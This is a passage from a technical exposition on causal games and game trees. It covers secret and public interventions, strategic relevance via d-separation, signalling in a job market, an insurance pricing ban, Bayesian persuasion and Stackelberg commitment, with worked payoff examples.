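In a game tree, each path from the root to a leaf is one complete way the game can go. An information set groups the points that a player cannot tell apart when choosing. Vonk and colleagues present their deterrence example in several forms, including a version in which a state threatens to retaliate and either means it or is bluffing. The adversary decides whether to attack without knowing which. The payoffs are, with the state's first:

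| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| State means it | (−1000, −1000) | (1, −1) |
| State bluffs | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The survey lists two equilibria. In one, the state is sincere and the adversary holds back. In the other, the state bluffs and the adversary attacks. There is also a third, in which the state is sincere with probability 1/1000 and the adversary attacks with the same probability.

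The tree starts with the state's choice and continues with the adversary's, whose two decision points form one information set. Hammond and colleagues intervene by replacing the probabilities on the branches at a point in the tree. Replacing them before solving the game gives the pre-policy answer, and replacing them afterwards gives the post-policy one. Suppose the players are in the equilibrium where the state bluffs and the adversary attacks, and an outsider makes the state mean its threat. If the adversary doesn't find out before choosing, it attacks and both get −1000. If it does, it holds back and the state gets 1. The tree can represent both cases, so a graph is not necessary to tell a secret intervention from a public one.

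Smithline calls the graph and the tree "two views of the same underlying object". This is right for equilibria, since Hammond and colleagues prove that translating a game from one form into the other preserves its Nash equilibria. The claim needs qualifying for interventions, because a tree puts all the variables in one order. Suppose someone installs a device that makes the state retaliate if and only if there is an attack. An adversary who knows about the device expects −1000 from attacking and 0 from holding back, so it holds back and both players get 0. But the state's choice comes first in the tree, and an intervention there can depend only on what came earlier, so one has to redraw the tree with the adversary's move first. The graph has no arrow between the two decisions, so one can represent the device by adding an arrow from the attack to the retaliation.

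The order of moves in the tree matters even more for counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a case already observed. Suppose that in the third equilibrium the state bluffed and the adversary attacked. Would the adversary have attacked if the state had meant the threat? The standard procedure for trees changes the state's choice and then restores the original probabilities on everything below it. If the state's move comes first, the adversary's choice is drawn again and the probability of attack is 1/1000, but if the adversary's move comes first, the attack has already happened and its probability is 1. Both trees represent the same game, since neither player sees the other's move. Hammond and colleagues show that moving all the randomness to chance events at the top of the tree can fix this. Their structural version of a causal game has separate random variables from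 the start, and it gives a probability of 1 here because nothing the adversary could observe has changed.

### Sending an explicit warning

The survey's causal-game version is the earlier example of explicit and vague warnings, in which the state is strong half the time and the adversary sees both the warning and the state's strength. In the tree, the state chooses its message at two separate points, one for each level of strength, so an order to always send an explicit warning has to change both. An ordinary tree doesn't mark these points as the same decision, so Hammond and colleagues group such points into "intervention sets", which the modeller has to supply from knowledge of the situation. In the graph, the two points are already a single variable. The graph also shows that the message doesn't directly affect the payoffs, because no arrows run from it to them, whereas checking this in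 the tree requires comparing the numbers at the leaves.

Vonk and colleagues count eight Nash equilibria, which is the number without randomisation. The adversary attacks a weak state and spares a strong one whichever message it sends, so the state may choose either message at each level of strength, which gives it four possible policies. The adversary must plan to attack a weak state that sends the message it doesn't normally send, or the state would switch to that message. The adversary may plan either response to a strong state that does so, because a strong state never sends that message in equilibrium. Each of the four policies can therefore be paired with two plans, which gives eight equilibria.

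As found earlier, a forced explicit warning gives the state 0 in the equilibrium that the survey picks. In two of the eight equilibria, however, a strong state normally sends vague warnings and the adversary plans to attack if it ever receives an explicit one. A strong state gets 0 if attacked and a weak one gets −1, so a secret order to warn explicitly yields −1/2 on average. If the order is public, the adversary has to give up this plan, and the state expects 0 in every case. Vonk and colleagues leave out pre-policy interventions because they see no further consequences for using the models in practice. Secret and public orders do give the same result in the equilibrium they picked. In the version with bluffing, however, the two results were 1 and −1000, so anyone using the model to advise a government would have to find out whether the adversary will hear of the order.

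A plan to attack a strong state is not credible, since the adversary would lose 1000 by carrying it out. Requiring best responses in every subgame, a part of the game that can be analysed on its own, excludes this plan. The tree is sufficient for that here, but graphs can reveal more subgames. Hammond and colleagues change the job-market game so that the firm's profit depends on whether the worker has a degree and no longer on temperament. The tree still has no proper subgame, because the firm cannot tell hard-working applicants from lazy ones. The graph shows that the firm no longer needs to know the applicant's temperament, so its decision can form a subgame. Requiring a best response there determines what the firm would do with a graduate it never expected to meet, and the effect of a secret order to study depended on that choice.

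### Choosing a formalism

The two original equations are the best tool for the two-firm market under a public order, and there is no need to draw a mechanised graph. This holds as long as every agent learns of the change and has a single best response. Working out how long adjustment takes, or whether it ends, requires a model of the adjustment process. Hammond and colleagues themselves say that causal games may be the wrong choice for general dynamical systems, because the loops in a causal game represent only equilibrium between decision rules.

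Trees are better for games in which some variables arise only on some paths. If the state can also stay silent, and silence ends the game, the tone of its warning has no value on that path. A tree ends there, while a graph needs a dummy value for the tone. Trees also represent more naturally cases where A depends on B in some circumstances and B depends on A in others. Game theorists have developed many refinements of equilibrium for trees that nobody has yet extended to graphs.

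Causal games are most useful when there are many variables with few direct dependencies between them, or when a study needs secret and public versions of the same change. A game tree does not show which decision rules depend on which others, so after a public change one generally has to solve the whole tree again. A causal game's graph often shows in advance that some of the rules will not change.

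## Which decision rules respond to a change

A secret intervention leaves every decision rule unchanged. When the agents learn of a change, some may still have no reason to respond, and we can often tell which ones from the arrows in the game's graph, without knowing the payoffs or probabilities. Koller and Milch devised this method to solve large games piece by piece, and Hammond and colleagues extended it to cover interventions.

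### Open and closed paths

The method relies on d-separation, a way to tell from a graph whether learning one variable can reveal anything about another. Information can travel along a path of arrows in either direction, and whether it gets through depends on what one already knows:

- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), the path is open until one knows B, which closes it.
- Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path is closed until one knows B or something that B affects, which opens it.

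If no path between two variables is open, they are independent given what one knows, whatever the numbers in the tables.

In the job-market game, an applicant's temperament affects whether they get a degree, and the degree affects whether the firm hires them. Once we know that an applicant has a degree, learning that the firm hired them reveals nothing more about their temperament, because the firm saw only the degree.

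Two arrows also meet at the degree, one from the worker's temperament and one from the worker's decision rule. We can't tell from the rule alone whether a given applicant is hard-working. But if the rule is that only hard workers study, an applicant with a degree must be hard-working. A degree is a signal because observing it opens this path between the rule and temperament.

### Two tests for relevance

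Start with the mechanised graph without any arrows between mechanism variables. Hammond and colleagues prove that, under best response, a mechanism variable is relevant to an agent's decision rule if it passes at least one of two tests, and otherwise not:

- **Payoff test:** given the decision and everything the agent observes when making it, an open path leads from the mechanism to one of the agent's utilities that the decision can affect.
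- **Observation test:** with nothing known, an open path leads from the mechanism to something the agent observes.

(If the decision can't affect any of the agent's own utilities, every rule is a best response and nothing is relevant.)

The two tests correspond to two parts of the agent's expected payoff:

Σ P(observation) × P(action | observation) × E[payoff | action, observation]

The agent chooses the middle factor. The payoff test finds the mechanisms that can change the last factor, and the observation test finds those that can change the first. The probability of an observation doesn't affect which action is best after it, unless that probability is zero, in which case every action is equally good. The observation test therefore matters only for observations that might have zero probability.

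Koller and Milch's strategic relevance uses the payoff test alone, which amounts to requiring sensible choices even in those situations. They applied it only to the effect of one decision rule on another. In a 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues extended it to the tables of chance and utility variables. For the job-market game, the tests give:

| Mechanism | Relevant to the worker's rule? | Relevant to the firm's rule? |
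|---|---|---|
| The other agent's rule | Yes, payoff test | Yes, both tests |
| The agent's own payoffs | Yes, payoff test | Yes, payoff test |
| The other agent's payoffs | No | No |
| Share of hard workers | Yes, observation test only | Yes, both tests |

Best-response relevance thus leaves six arrows, and strategic relevance leaves five because it also drops the arrow from the share of hard workers to the worker's decision rule.

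Relevance can run in only one direction. In Koller and Milch's tree example, a homeowner deciding whether to poison a tree needs to know whether her neighbour would call a tree doctor. The neighbour doesn't need to know her decision rule, because he sees whether the tree looks sick, and given that, the cause makes no difference to whether it will die.

A player who sees another's action may still need to know the decision rule behind it. Koller and Milch also describe a card game in which one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player has to know the first player's rule to judge what the bet implies about the card, just as the firm has to know which workers study.

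A graph of the decision rules alone, with arrows for strategic relevance, is a relevance graph. If it has no loops, one can solve the decisions one at a time. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* still relies on Koller and Milch's criterion. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* draws relevance graphs to compare three arrangements of learning agents: leaving them to organise themselves, having a coordinator send signals to all of them, and intervening on just one. (Papers differ on which way the arrows point. Here they run from the mechanism that matters to the rule it matters for.)

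### What an arrow guarantees

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains what Koller and Milch proved. If their test finds no open path, one decision rule is not strategically relevant to the other under any choice of parameters. An open path means that some choice of parameters makes the rule relevant, though not necessarily the parameters of the game being studied.

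Suppose the firm gained 1, instead of losing 2, from hiring a lazy worker. It would want to hire every applicant, whether or not they went to university. The graph would not change, so the test would still give an arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's.

Even when a mechanism is relevant under the game's numbers, a particular change to it may have no effect. If half of the workers are hard-working, nobody studies, and the firm hires everyone without a degree, raising the firm's gain per hard worker from 3 to 4 leaves both decision rules unchanged.

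If no sequence of arrows leads from the changed mechanism to a decision rule, the change doesn't affect which rules the agent might adopt in equilibrium, as long as the rest of the game still has an equilibrium. The agent could still switch from one of these rules to another, because the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs.

### Effects that pass through another agent

A change in the cost of studying can alter hiring by changing the worker's rule, even though no arrow leads from the worker's payoffs to the firm's rule.

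Suppose one worker in four is hard-working. As found earlier, there is an equilibrium in which all hard workers and two-thirds of lazy ones study, and the firm hires each graduate with probability 2/5 and never hires non-graduates. If the lazy worker's cost of studying rises from 2 to 6, lazy workers no longer study even if a degree guarantees a job, because a job is worth only 5. There is now an equilibrium in which only hard workers study and the firm hires every graduate, although the firm's payoffs are the same as before.

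A smaller increase, from 2 to 3, has a less obvious effect:

| Lazy worker's cost | Lazy workers who study | Graduates hired | Hard worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2 | −1/4 |
| 6 | None | All | 4 | 3/4 |

Raising the cost to 3 changes the firm's rule but not the worker's, even though the cost can affect the firm only through the worker's rule. If the firm kept hiring two-fifths of graduates, lazy workers would stop studying. All graduates would then be hard-working, and the firm would want to hire more of them. The rules are in equilibrium again only when the firm hires three-fifths of graduates and two-thirds of lazy workers still study. Finding out which rules change requires solving the game, because the arrows show only which ones can.

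The higher cost makes the better equilibrium possible but does not guarantee it. At all three costs there is another equilibrium in which nobody studies, the firm hires nobody without a degree, and it would hire a graduate with probability at most 1/5. When the cost is 6, this equilibrium is hard to believe, because a firm that met a graduate should conclude that only a hard worker would have studied.

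### Hiding education from the firm

An intervention can also change what agents observe. Suppose a law forbids the firm to look at degrees. This deletes the arrow from the worker's decision to the firm's. Studying no longer helps anyone get a job, so nobody studies. The firm has to treat all applicants alike, so it hires everybody if at least a third are hard-working and nobody otherwise.

With one in two, the worker's expected payoff is 5, matching the best original equilibrium, and the firm still earns 1/2. With one in four and the original costs, the worker gets 0 instead of the 1/4 in the equilibrium above, and the firm gets −1/4 either way. But if studying costs a lazy worker 6, the law can lower the firm's payoff, since it may eliminate the equilibrium that gave the firm 3/4.

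Mishra and colleagues point out that hiding the degree also removes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule. They call this a side effect and give a general condition for it. An intervention that gives a variable a new table, with new parents, removes an arrow between two mechanisms if it cuts a link into that variable on every open path behind the arrow and the new parents don't open another path. An intervention that opens a path where there was none adds an arrow.

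The law leaves an arrow from the firm's rule to the worker's rule. With these payoffs, the worker ignores the firm's rule because studying only lowers the worker's payoff. But if a degree made a job more enjoyable, the worker would care how likely the firm was to hire.

Compulsory university also removes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's. That arrow exists because of two open paths. One runs from the worker's rule to the degree, back to temperament and on to the firm's payoff. The other runs directly from the worker's rule to the degree, which the firm observes. Both paths enter the degree variable, so fixing it breaks both. Mishra and colleagues define a minimum intervention set as the smallest set of variables that contains, for every open path, at least one variable that the path enters. They propose the size of this set as a measure of how robust a dependence is to outside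 interference. In this case the set contains only the worker's decision about the degree.

The firm's behaviour can change even when an arrow is removed. If one worker in four is hard-working and all workers are publicly ordered to study, only a quarter of graduates are hard-working, so the firm stops hiring graduates. The missing arrow means that, after the order, the firm has no reason to consider what workers would have chosen. The arrow is removed only if the firm knows of the order.

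Mishra and colleagues call an intervention incentive invariant if it neither adds nor removes any arrows between mechanisms. The term can mislead, because such an intervention can still change how agents behave in equilibrium. For example, raising the lazy worker's cost to 6 is incentive invariant, but it can move the firm from hiring two-fifths of graduates to hiring all of them.

In a more striking example, the firm can see temperament as well as education. It then hires all hard workers and no lazy ones, so nobody has a reason to study. The intervention still satisfies the definition, because the worker's rule determines which kinds of applicant the firm meets and so passes the observation test. Under strategic relevance, the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's disappears, which better matches the fact that workers no longer use education as a signal.

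### Banning different prices for new customers

Hammond and colleagues apply causal games to UK home insurance, where firms attract new customers with low prices and charge more at renewal. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban firms from charging new and existing customers different prices. It expected fewer customers to switch, switchers to pay more, renewing customers to pay less, and customers to be better off on average.

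In the model, two firms set whole-pound prices after seeing which firm the customer is already with. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer. The first firm has 60% of the customers. At each firm, 72% of customers are savvy and can switch at a cost of £38, and the rest never switch. The ban is a pre-policy intervention that deletes the arrows from the customer's current firm to the two prices.

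Hammond and colleagues report that before the ban, both firms charge £206 to new customers and £244 to existing ones, the most that savvy customers will pay without switching. After the ban, the first firm charges £288 and the second £250. The average customer's benefit, net of the price, falls from £52 to about £23, because the firms would rather exploit the customers who never leave than compete for the others. The share of customers who switch, averaged equally over the equilibria, falls from 36% to 21.6%.

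These prices are not an equilibrium. If the first firm's savvy customers stay, the second firm earns 0.4 × £44 = £17.60 per customer in the market, but it could earn £36 by charging £296, without losing any customers. If the savvy customers leave, the first firm earns 0.6 × 0.28 × £82, or about £13.80, but it could keep them and earn £48.60 by charging £287.

No pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium after the ban. A firm that is losing its savvy customers always gains by cutting its price enough to keep them. If nobody leaves, the firms raise their prices until both charge £296, and then the second firm gains by dropping to £257 and taking the first firm's savvy customers. The firms therefore have to randomise their prices. The reported switching before the ban is not an equilibrium outcome either, because a firm whose savvy customers leave at £244 can keep them by charging £243. With fixed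 prices, nobody switches in equilibrium before the ban, so the ban cannot reduce switching.

The main conclusion still holds, however. One can rule out any price that does worse than some other price whatever the rival charges, then repeat this with the remaining prices. This leaves no price below £249, so every customer pays more than before the ban.

Hammond and colleagues also combine the ban with abolishing switching costs, and report that both firms then charge £224 and customers gain £20 on average. But if customers stay where they are at equal prices, each firm would do better by charging £223 and taking the other's savvy customers. If the remaining customers still never switch, the firms randomise again, the average price is about £235, and customers gain about £9.

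### When more information hurts

A single decision-maker can't lose by receiving free information, because they can always ignore it. Hammond and colleagues, citing Ponssard (1976), note that this isn't true in games if the other agents know about the information.

For example, when the two firms choose quantities without seeing each other's output, each produces 40 and earns 1600. If firm 2 sees firm 1's output and then chooses its best response, firm 1 does best to produce 60, which leaves firm 2 with only 900.

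The arrows change as well. Originally each firm's plan was strategically relevant to the other's. Once firm 2 sees firm 1's actual output, only firm 1 still needs to know the other's plan. If firm 1 didn't know that firm 2 would see its output, it would produce 40 as before, and firm 2 would still earn 1600.

### Choosing what others will learn

In 2011, Kamenica and Gentzkow studied how someone can influence another person's decision by choosing what that person will learn, a problem known as Bayesian persuasion. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) contrasts this with using payments to influence the decision.

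*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through the standard example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and can choose the investigation but can't falsify its result. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that reveals the truth leads to a conviction with probability 0.3.

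The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability x when the defendant is innocent. The judge convicts on such a result if

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 1/2

which means x ≤ 3/7. At x = 3/7, the probability of conviction is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The judge understands all this and still convicts twice as often as under full information. The judge also decides correctly with probability 0.7, no more than by acquitting everyone.

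In a causal game, the prosecutor's choice of investigation is a pre-policy intervention on the table that governs the investigation's result, and the judge responds to that choice. If the prosecutor secretly replaced the investigation with one that always pointed to guilt, the judge would convict every time.

The same calculation applies to the job market. Suppose that one worker in four is hard-working and that a free test replaces the degree. Every hard worker passes, and a lazy worker passes with probability 2/3. A third of those who pass are then hard-working, which is just enough that the firm is willing to hire them all. With a slightly stricter test, the firm would strictly prefer to hire them. Three-quarters of workers get a job, and the worker's expected payoff is 15/4.

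In the equilibrium with degrees, the same proportions of hard and lazy workers studied, but the payoff was only 1/4. Studying was costly, and the firm could hire only two-fifths of graduates, because if it had hired more, every lazy worker would have studied too. With the test, the firm doesn't need to keep anyone indifferent.

The prosecutor's advantage depends on being bound to report what the investigation finds. A prosecutor who could announce any result would always announce guilt, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses this example to study when such a commitment is valuable.

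## Committing to a decision rule before others choose

The prosecutor gained from being bound to an investigation before the judge ruled. An agent commits when it fixes its decision rule and the others learn of it before they choose theirs. The agent that commits is the leader, and the agents that respond are followers. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. In the market with two firms, firm 1 would become the leader by publicly fixing its output at 60, which would raise its profit from 1600 to 1800.

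In a causal game, a leader commits to a decision rule through the hard pre-policy intervention do(Π₁ = π₁), which fixes its decision rule Π₁ to the value π₁. A public order from outside, such as compulsory university, is formally the same operation, but in a commitment the leader chooses the rule in its own interest.

### Giving up the better action

Mishra and colleagues illustrate commitment with a game from a 2010 paper by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer. The leader chooses T or B and the follower chooses L or R, without seeing the leader's action. The payoffs are, with the leader's first:

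| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Leader plays B | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |

T gives the leader 1 more than B whatever the follower does, so T dominates. The follower's best reply to T is L. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (T, L), where the leader gets 2.

If the leader commits to B, the follower prefers R, which gives it 2 instead of 0, and the leader gets 3. The leader would then prefer to switch to T and get 4, but a follower who expected the switch would play L, so the leader benefits from a commitment that rules the switch out.

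A mixture does better still. Suppose the leader commits to playing T with probability p. The follower expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so R is at least as good when

2(1 − p) ≥ p

which means p ≤ 2/3. While the follower plays R, the leader expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. It therefore wants p to be as high as possible without driving the follower to L.

| Leader's commitment | Follower's reply | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
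|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | R | 3 | 2 |
| T with probability 1/2 | R | 7/2 | 1 |
| T with probability 2/3 | R, if it breaks the tie that way | 11/3 | 2/3 |

The follower has to know the leader's probabilities but must not see the leader's action before replying. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a mixture differs from choosing at random which action to commit to. If the leader drew T with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, then announced the result, the follower would answer T with L and B with R. The leader would expect (2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × 3 = 7/3, less than the 3 it gets by committing to B. In the mechanised graph, the follower's rule responds to Π₁, but the game's own graph has no arrow from the leader's action to the follower's decision.

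### The tie at two-thirds

At p = 2/3 the follower expects a payoff of 2/3 from either action. If it plays L, the leader gets 1 + p = 5/3, which is less than it had without commitment. As in earlier examples, the effect of this intervention is therefore a set, with the leader's payoff anywhere from 5/3 to 11/3. Mishra and colleagues arrive at 11/3 because their formula for the follower's reply breaks the tie in favor of R.

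Under that convention, called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks every tie in the leader's favour. The leader can do nearly as well without it. With p = 0.66, the follower strictly prefers R and the leader gets 3.66. The leader can get as close to 11/3 as it likes this way, but reaches it only if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour.

Ties like this one are normal. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either a pure action to which the follower has only one best reply or a mixture to which the follower has another best reply that is worse for the leader.

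The example shows why. As long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate with p, so the leader keeps moving p in one direction until p reaches 0 or 1, which is a pure action, or the follower becomes indifferent. The leader is safe at the point of indifference only if both replies give it the same payoff. This happens in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but almost never with random payoffs.

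A leader who stops just short of the tie still runs a risk, because a follower who barely prefers R may choose L by mistake. At p = 0.66, the follower loses 0.02 from that mistake and the leader loses 2. At p = 0.6, the follower loses 0.2, and the leader gives up only 1/15 compared with the ideal 11/3. For this reason, Bulinski and colleagues recommend robust methods, in which the leader prepares for any reply close enough to the follower's best.

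### When commitment pays at least as much as equilibrium

With one follower, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in its best Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can commit to its own strategy from that equilibrium. Every action that the follower uses in the equilibrium is then still a best reply, and the leader's equilibrium payoff is an average of its payoffs from those actions. At least one of them therefore gives the leader no less than its equilibrium payoff, and the follower will choose that action or another best reply that is at least as good for the leader.

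von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, also cover followers who are not obliging. Depending on how the follower breaks ties, the leader's payoff can then lie anywhere in an interval. As *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) restates their result, the lowest point of the interval is at least the leader's worst Nash payoff and the highest is at least its best one. The lowest point may still fall short of the best Nash payoff. For an extreme case, suppose that the follower gets 0 whatever happens. Any reply is then a best reply, and no commitment can secure the one that the leader wants.

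Committing to a pure action carries no such guarantee. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time, and the leader's expected payoff is 0. If the leader commits to heads, the follower shows tails and the leader loses 1. If the leader commits to an even mixture, its expected payoff is 0 whatever the follower does. Conitzer notes that in every two-player zero-sum game, the best commitment to a mixture neither helps nor hurts the leader, as John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies.

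Pure commitments have another limit. *On the commitment value* shows that in games without accidental ties, a pure action can be the leader's best commitment only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's reply. If it doesn't, as with (B, R) above, the leader would gain by switching to another action while the follower's reply stayed the same. Because the follower strictly prefers that reply, the leader can shift a little probability to the better action without changing the reply, and this raises the leader's payoff. So if any commitment beats the leader's best equilibrium, the best commitment is a mixture, and by the result of Bulinski and colleagues it almost always leaves the follower with a tie between replies.

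The comparison extends to correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player gains by disobeying. If the leader takes the mediator's place and commits to its own part, only the follower needs a reason to obey. Removing the leader's condition cannot lower its best achievable payoff, so the leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives this argument as an easy proof of a result by von Stengel and Zamir. With one follower, the leader always has an optimal commitment that recommends the same action every time, which is equivalent to committing to an ordinary mixed strategy.

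### Finding the best commitment

Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the leader's best mixture. For each of the follower's actions, their method finds the mixture that gives the leader the highest expected payoff among those to which that action is a best reply. It then selects the best of these mixtures for the leader. Each search is a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them.

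Write p_T and p_B for the probabilities of T and B. The program for R is

maximise 4p_T + 3p_B

subject to −p_T + 2p_B ≥ 0

p_T + p_B = 1

p_T ≥ 0, p_B ≥ 0

The first condition ensures that the follower does not prefer L. Its coefficients are the follower's payoff from R minus its payoff from L, which is 0 − 1 when the leader plays T and 2 − 0 when it plays B. The solution of this program is p_T = 2/3, with a value of 11/3. The program for L maximises 2p_T + p_B subject to p_T − 2p_B ≥ 0, and its solution is p_T = 1, with a value of 2. The leader therefore aims for R. Both programs build in the favourable tie-breaking by assuming that an indifferent follower chooses the reply the leader wants.

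If the follower has more actions, each program has one such condition for every alternative action. The time needed grows polynomially with the size of the game, whereas nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A game tree would be a poor starting point because the leader's first move has infinitely many branches, one for each mixture. Even with probabilities rounded to whole per cents, a leader with ten actions has more than four trillion mixtures to check.

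### A firm that commits to a hiring rule

An agent that observes something before acting can commit to a rule that depends on what it sees. In the job-market game, suppose that half of all workers are hard-working and the firm publicly binds itself to hire graduates with probability a and other applicants with probability b. The worker has four possible plans, so there are four programs:

- If nobody studies, the firm expects b − 1/2, which is at most 1/2.
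- If everybody studies, it expects a − 1/2, which is also at most 1/2.
- If only lazy workers study, the program has no solution, because a gap a − b large enough to attract lazy workers also attracts hard ones.
- If only hard workers study, the firm expects (4a − 1)/2 − b, and a − b must lie between 1/5 and 2/5.

The last program reaches its maximum at a = 1 and b = 3/5, where the firm's expected payoff is 9/10. In every equilibrium of the original game, the firm's expected payoff was 1/2.

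Education now separates the two types, which no equilibrium could achieve because the firm would have rejected everyone without a degree. The firm's commitment to hire three-fifths of workers without a degree keeps lazy workers away from university. The firm loses 2 on each worker it hires knowing they are lazy, but it no longer has to hire all the lazy workers.

Lazy workers are indifferent at b = 3/5, so this optimum also depends on how they break the tie. If they all studied, the firm would get 1/2 again. Setting b at 0.61 avoids the problem and still gives the firm 0.89.

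### How the follower fares

At b = 3/5, a hard worker's expected payoff is 4 and a lazy worker's is 3, the same as in the equilibrium where everybody studies. The average worker payoff is 7/2, down from 5 in the equilibrium where nobody studies. Whether the firm's commitment harms workers therefore depends on which equilibrium it replaces.

In the game with T and B, Mishra and colleagues point out that committing to B makes both players better off than in equilibrium, and conclude that commitment can improve social welfare. It can, but a leader who can commit to mixtures won't choose pure B. If the leader plays T with probability p, the follower gets 2(1 − p) as long as it plays R, which is less than its equilibrium payoff of 1 once p exceeds 1/2. At the leader's optimum, the follower gets 2/3. The total payoff is still higher than in equilibrium, 13/3 instead of 3, but the leader gains 5/3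 while the follower loses 1/3. The follower would be better off facing a leader who could commit only to pure actions, because that leader would choose B and the follower would get 2.

*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome. Here a leader could always play T and promise the follower 1 for playing R, which would leave the leader with 3 and the follower with 1. For any p above 2/3, the expected payment needed to keep the follower at R is 3p − 2, so the leader keeps 3 + p − (3p − 2) = 5 − 2p. This falls as p rises, so the best p is again 2/3, where the leader pays nothing.

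### Several followers

When a leader has two or more followers, they respond to one another as well as to the leader, so the result of a commitment depends on how the followers play among themselves. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) distinguishes several cases by how the followers play. Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions do not hold with three or more players.

A small example shows how the guarantee for the leader's worst outcome can fail. A leader and two followers each choose left or right. Each follower gets 1 if both followers choose the same side and 0 otherwise, whatever the leader does. The leader gets 0 if both followers choose the side it did not choose, and 1 otherwise.

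Without commitment, the followers are in equilibrium only if both go left, both go right, or each tosses a coin. The leader's best response gives it 1 in the first two cases and 3/4 in the third, so it gets at least 3/4 in every Nash equilibrium. If the leader commits to left, the followers may still both go right, since they care only about each other's choices, and the leader then gets 0. The most it can guarantee by committing is 1/2, with an even mixture of left and right. In a Nash equilibrium, the leader's choice must be a best response to the followers' choices, and commitment removes that requirement. If the followers choose the equilibrium that is best for the leader, it still gets 1.

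Private signals are also useful when there are several followers. Suppose the leader and follower A each get 1 if they show the same side of a coin while follower B shows the other side, and B loses 1 when that happens. If the leader commits to an ordinary mixed strategy and A chooses independently, each can expect at most 1/4. If the leader tosses a coin, secretly tells A the result and plays it, their coins always match and B guesses wrong half the time, so each expects 1/2. Conitzer and Korzhyk extended their single linear program to find correlated commitments of this kind.

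### Why the follower should believe it

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain in a conflict by removing their own options. If the leader could remove T, the follower would play R and the leader would get 3 instead of 2, even though T was the leader's better action whatever the follower did. Someone deciding alone could not gain this way, because they can always ignore an unwanted option. The leader gains only because the follower responds to the removal, so removing T in secret would lower the leader's payoff to 1.

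Saying "I will play B" does not have the same effect. Conitzer explains that in a very similar game, the leader would gain by going back on the statement whatever the follower does, so the follower expects it to. A Stackelberg model requires the commitment to be absolute and the follower to see it. In the causal game, do(Π₁ = π₁) meets the first requirement by definition, since it removes the leader's rationality relation and so its opportunity to reconsider. Treating the intervention as pre-policy meets the second. Neither step explains how a real leader could bind itself. Conitzer attributes a similar complaint to Schelling, who suggested that by the time a standard model includes commitment moves, it has left out what made them interesting.

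To study credibility, the game must include the means of commitment. Suppose the leader signs a contract under which it pays a third party a fine f whenever it plays T. Its payoffs from T become 2 − f and 4 − f, so B dominates if f is greater than 1. The follower can then rely on the leader to play B, and the leader gets 3 without paying the fine. The contract is an intervention on the leader's payoffs, and the leader's rule remains a best response throughout. This still assumes that someone will enforce the contract.

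Mixtures are harder to enforce because an observer who sees T cannot tell whether the leader drew it with probability 2/3 or chose it outright. A fine of exactly 1 would make the leader willing to mix, but the leader would then pay the fine every time it played T, and its expected payoff would be 3, no better than with B alone. To get close to 11/3, the leader needs something else, such as a sealed device that draws the action and that the follower can inspect, or enough repetitions for others to check how often it plays T.

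The model also takes for granted who leads. In the market with two firms, each would like to commit to an output of 60. If both do so before learning of the other's commitment, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Deciding who gets to commit requires either a fact about the situation, such as one firm building its factory first, or a larger game in which committing is itself a decision. (A later section considers commitments that depend on what the other player does.)

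Security is the main practical use of these models. A defender commits to a random schedule of patrols, and an attacker who has watched them chooses a target. Bulinski and colleagues list systems for Los Angeles airport, air marshals, the US Coast Guard and fare inspection on public transport. Credibility is less of a problem in many of these games. Conitzer describes a result by Korzhyk and colleagues for games in which the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is defended. If any resource that can guard a set of targets can also guard any subset of it, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender can then use the same schedule whether or not the attacker has been watching, and unlike the leader who promises B, it has no dominant action that would give it a reason to abandon the schedule.

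## When only some agents know of the intervention

An intervention can be public to some agents and secret from others, as when a regulator warns one firm about a new rule before its rival hears of it. Mishra and colleagues extend causal games to such cases. The market with three firms is a convenient first example because it has only one equilibrium.

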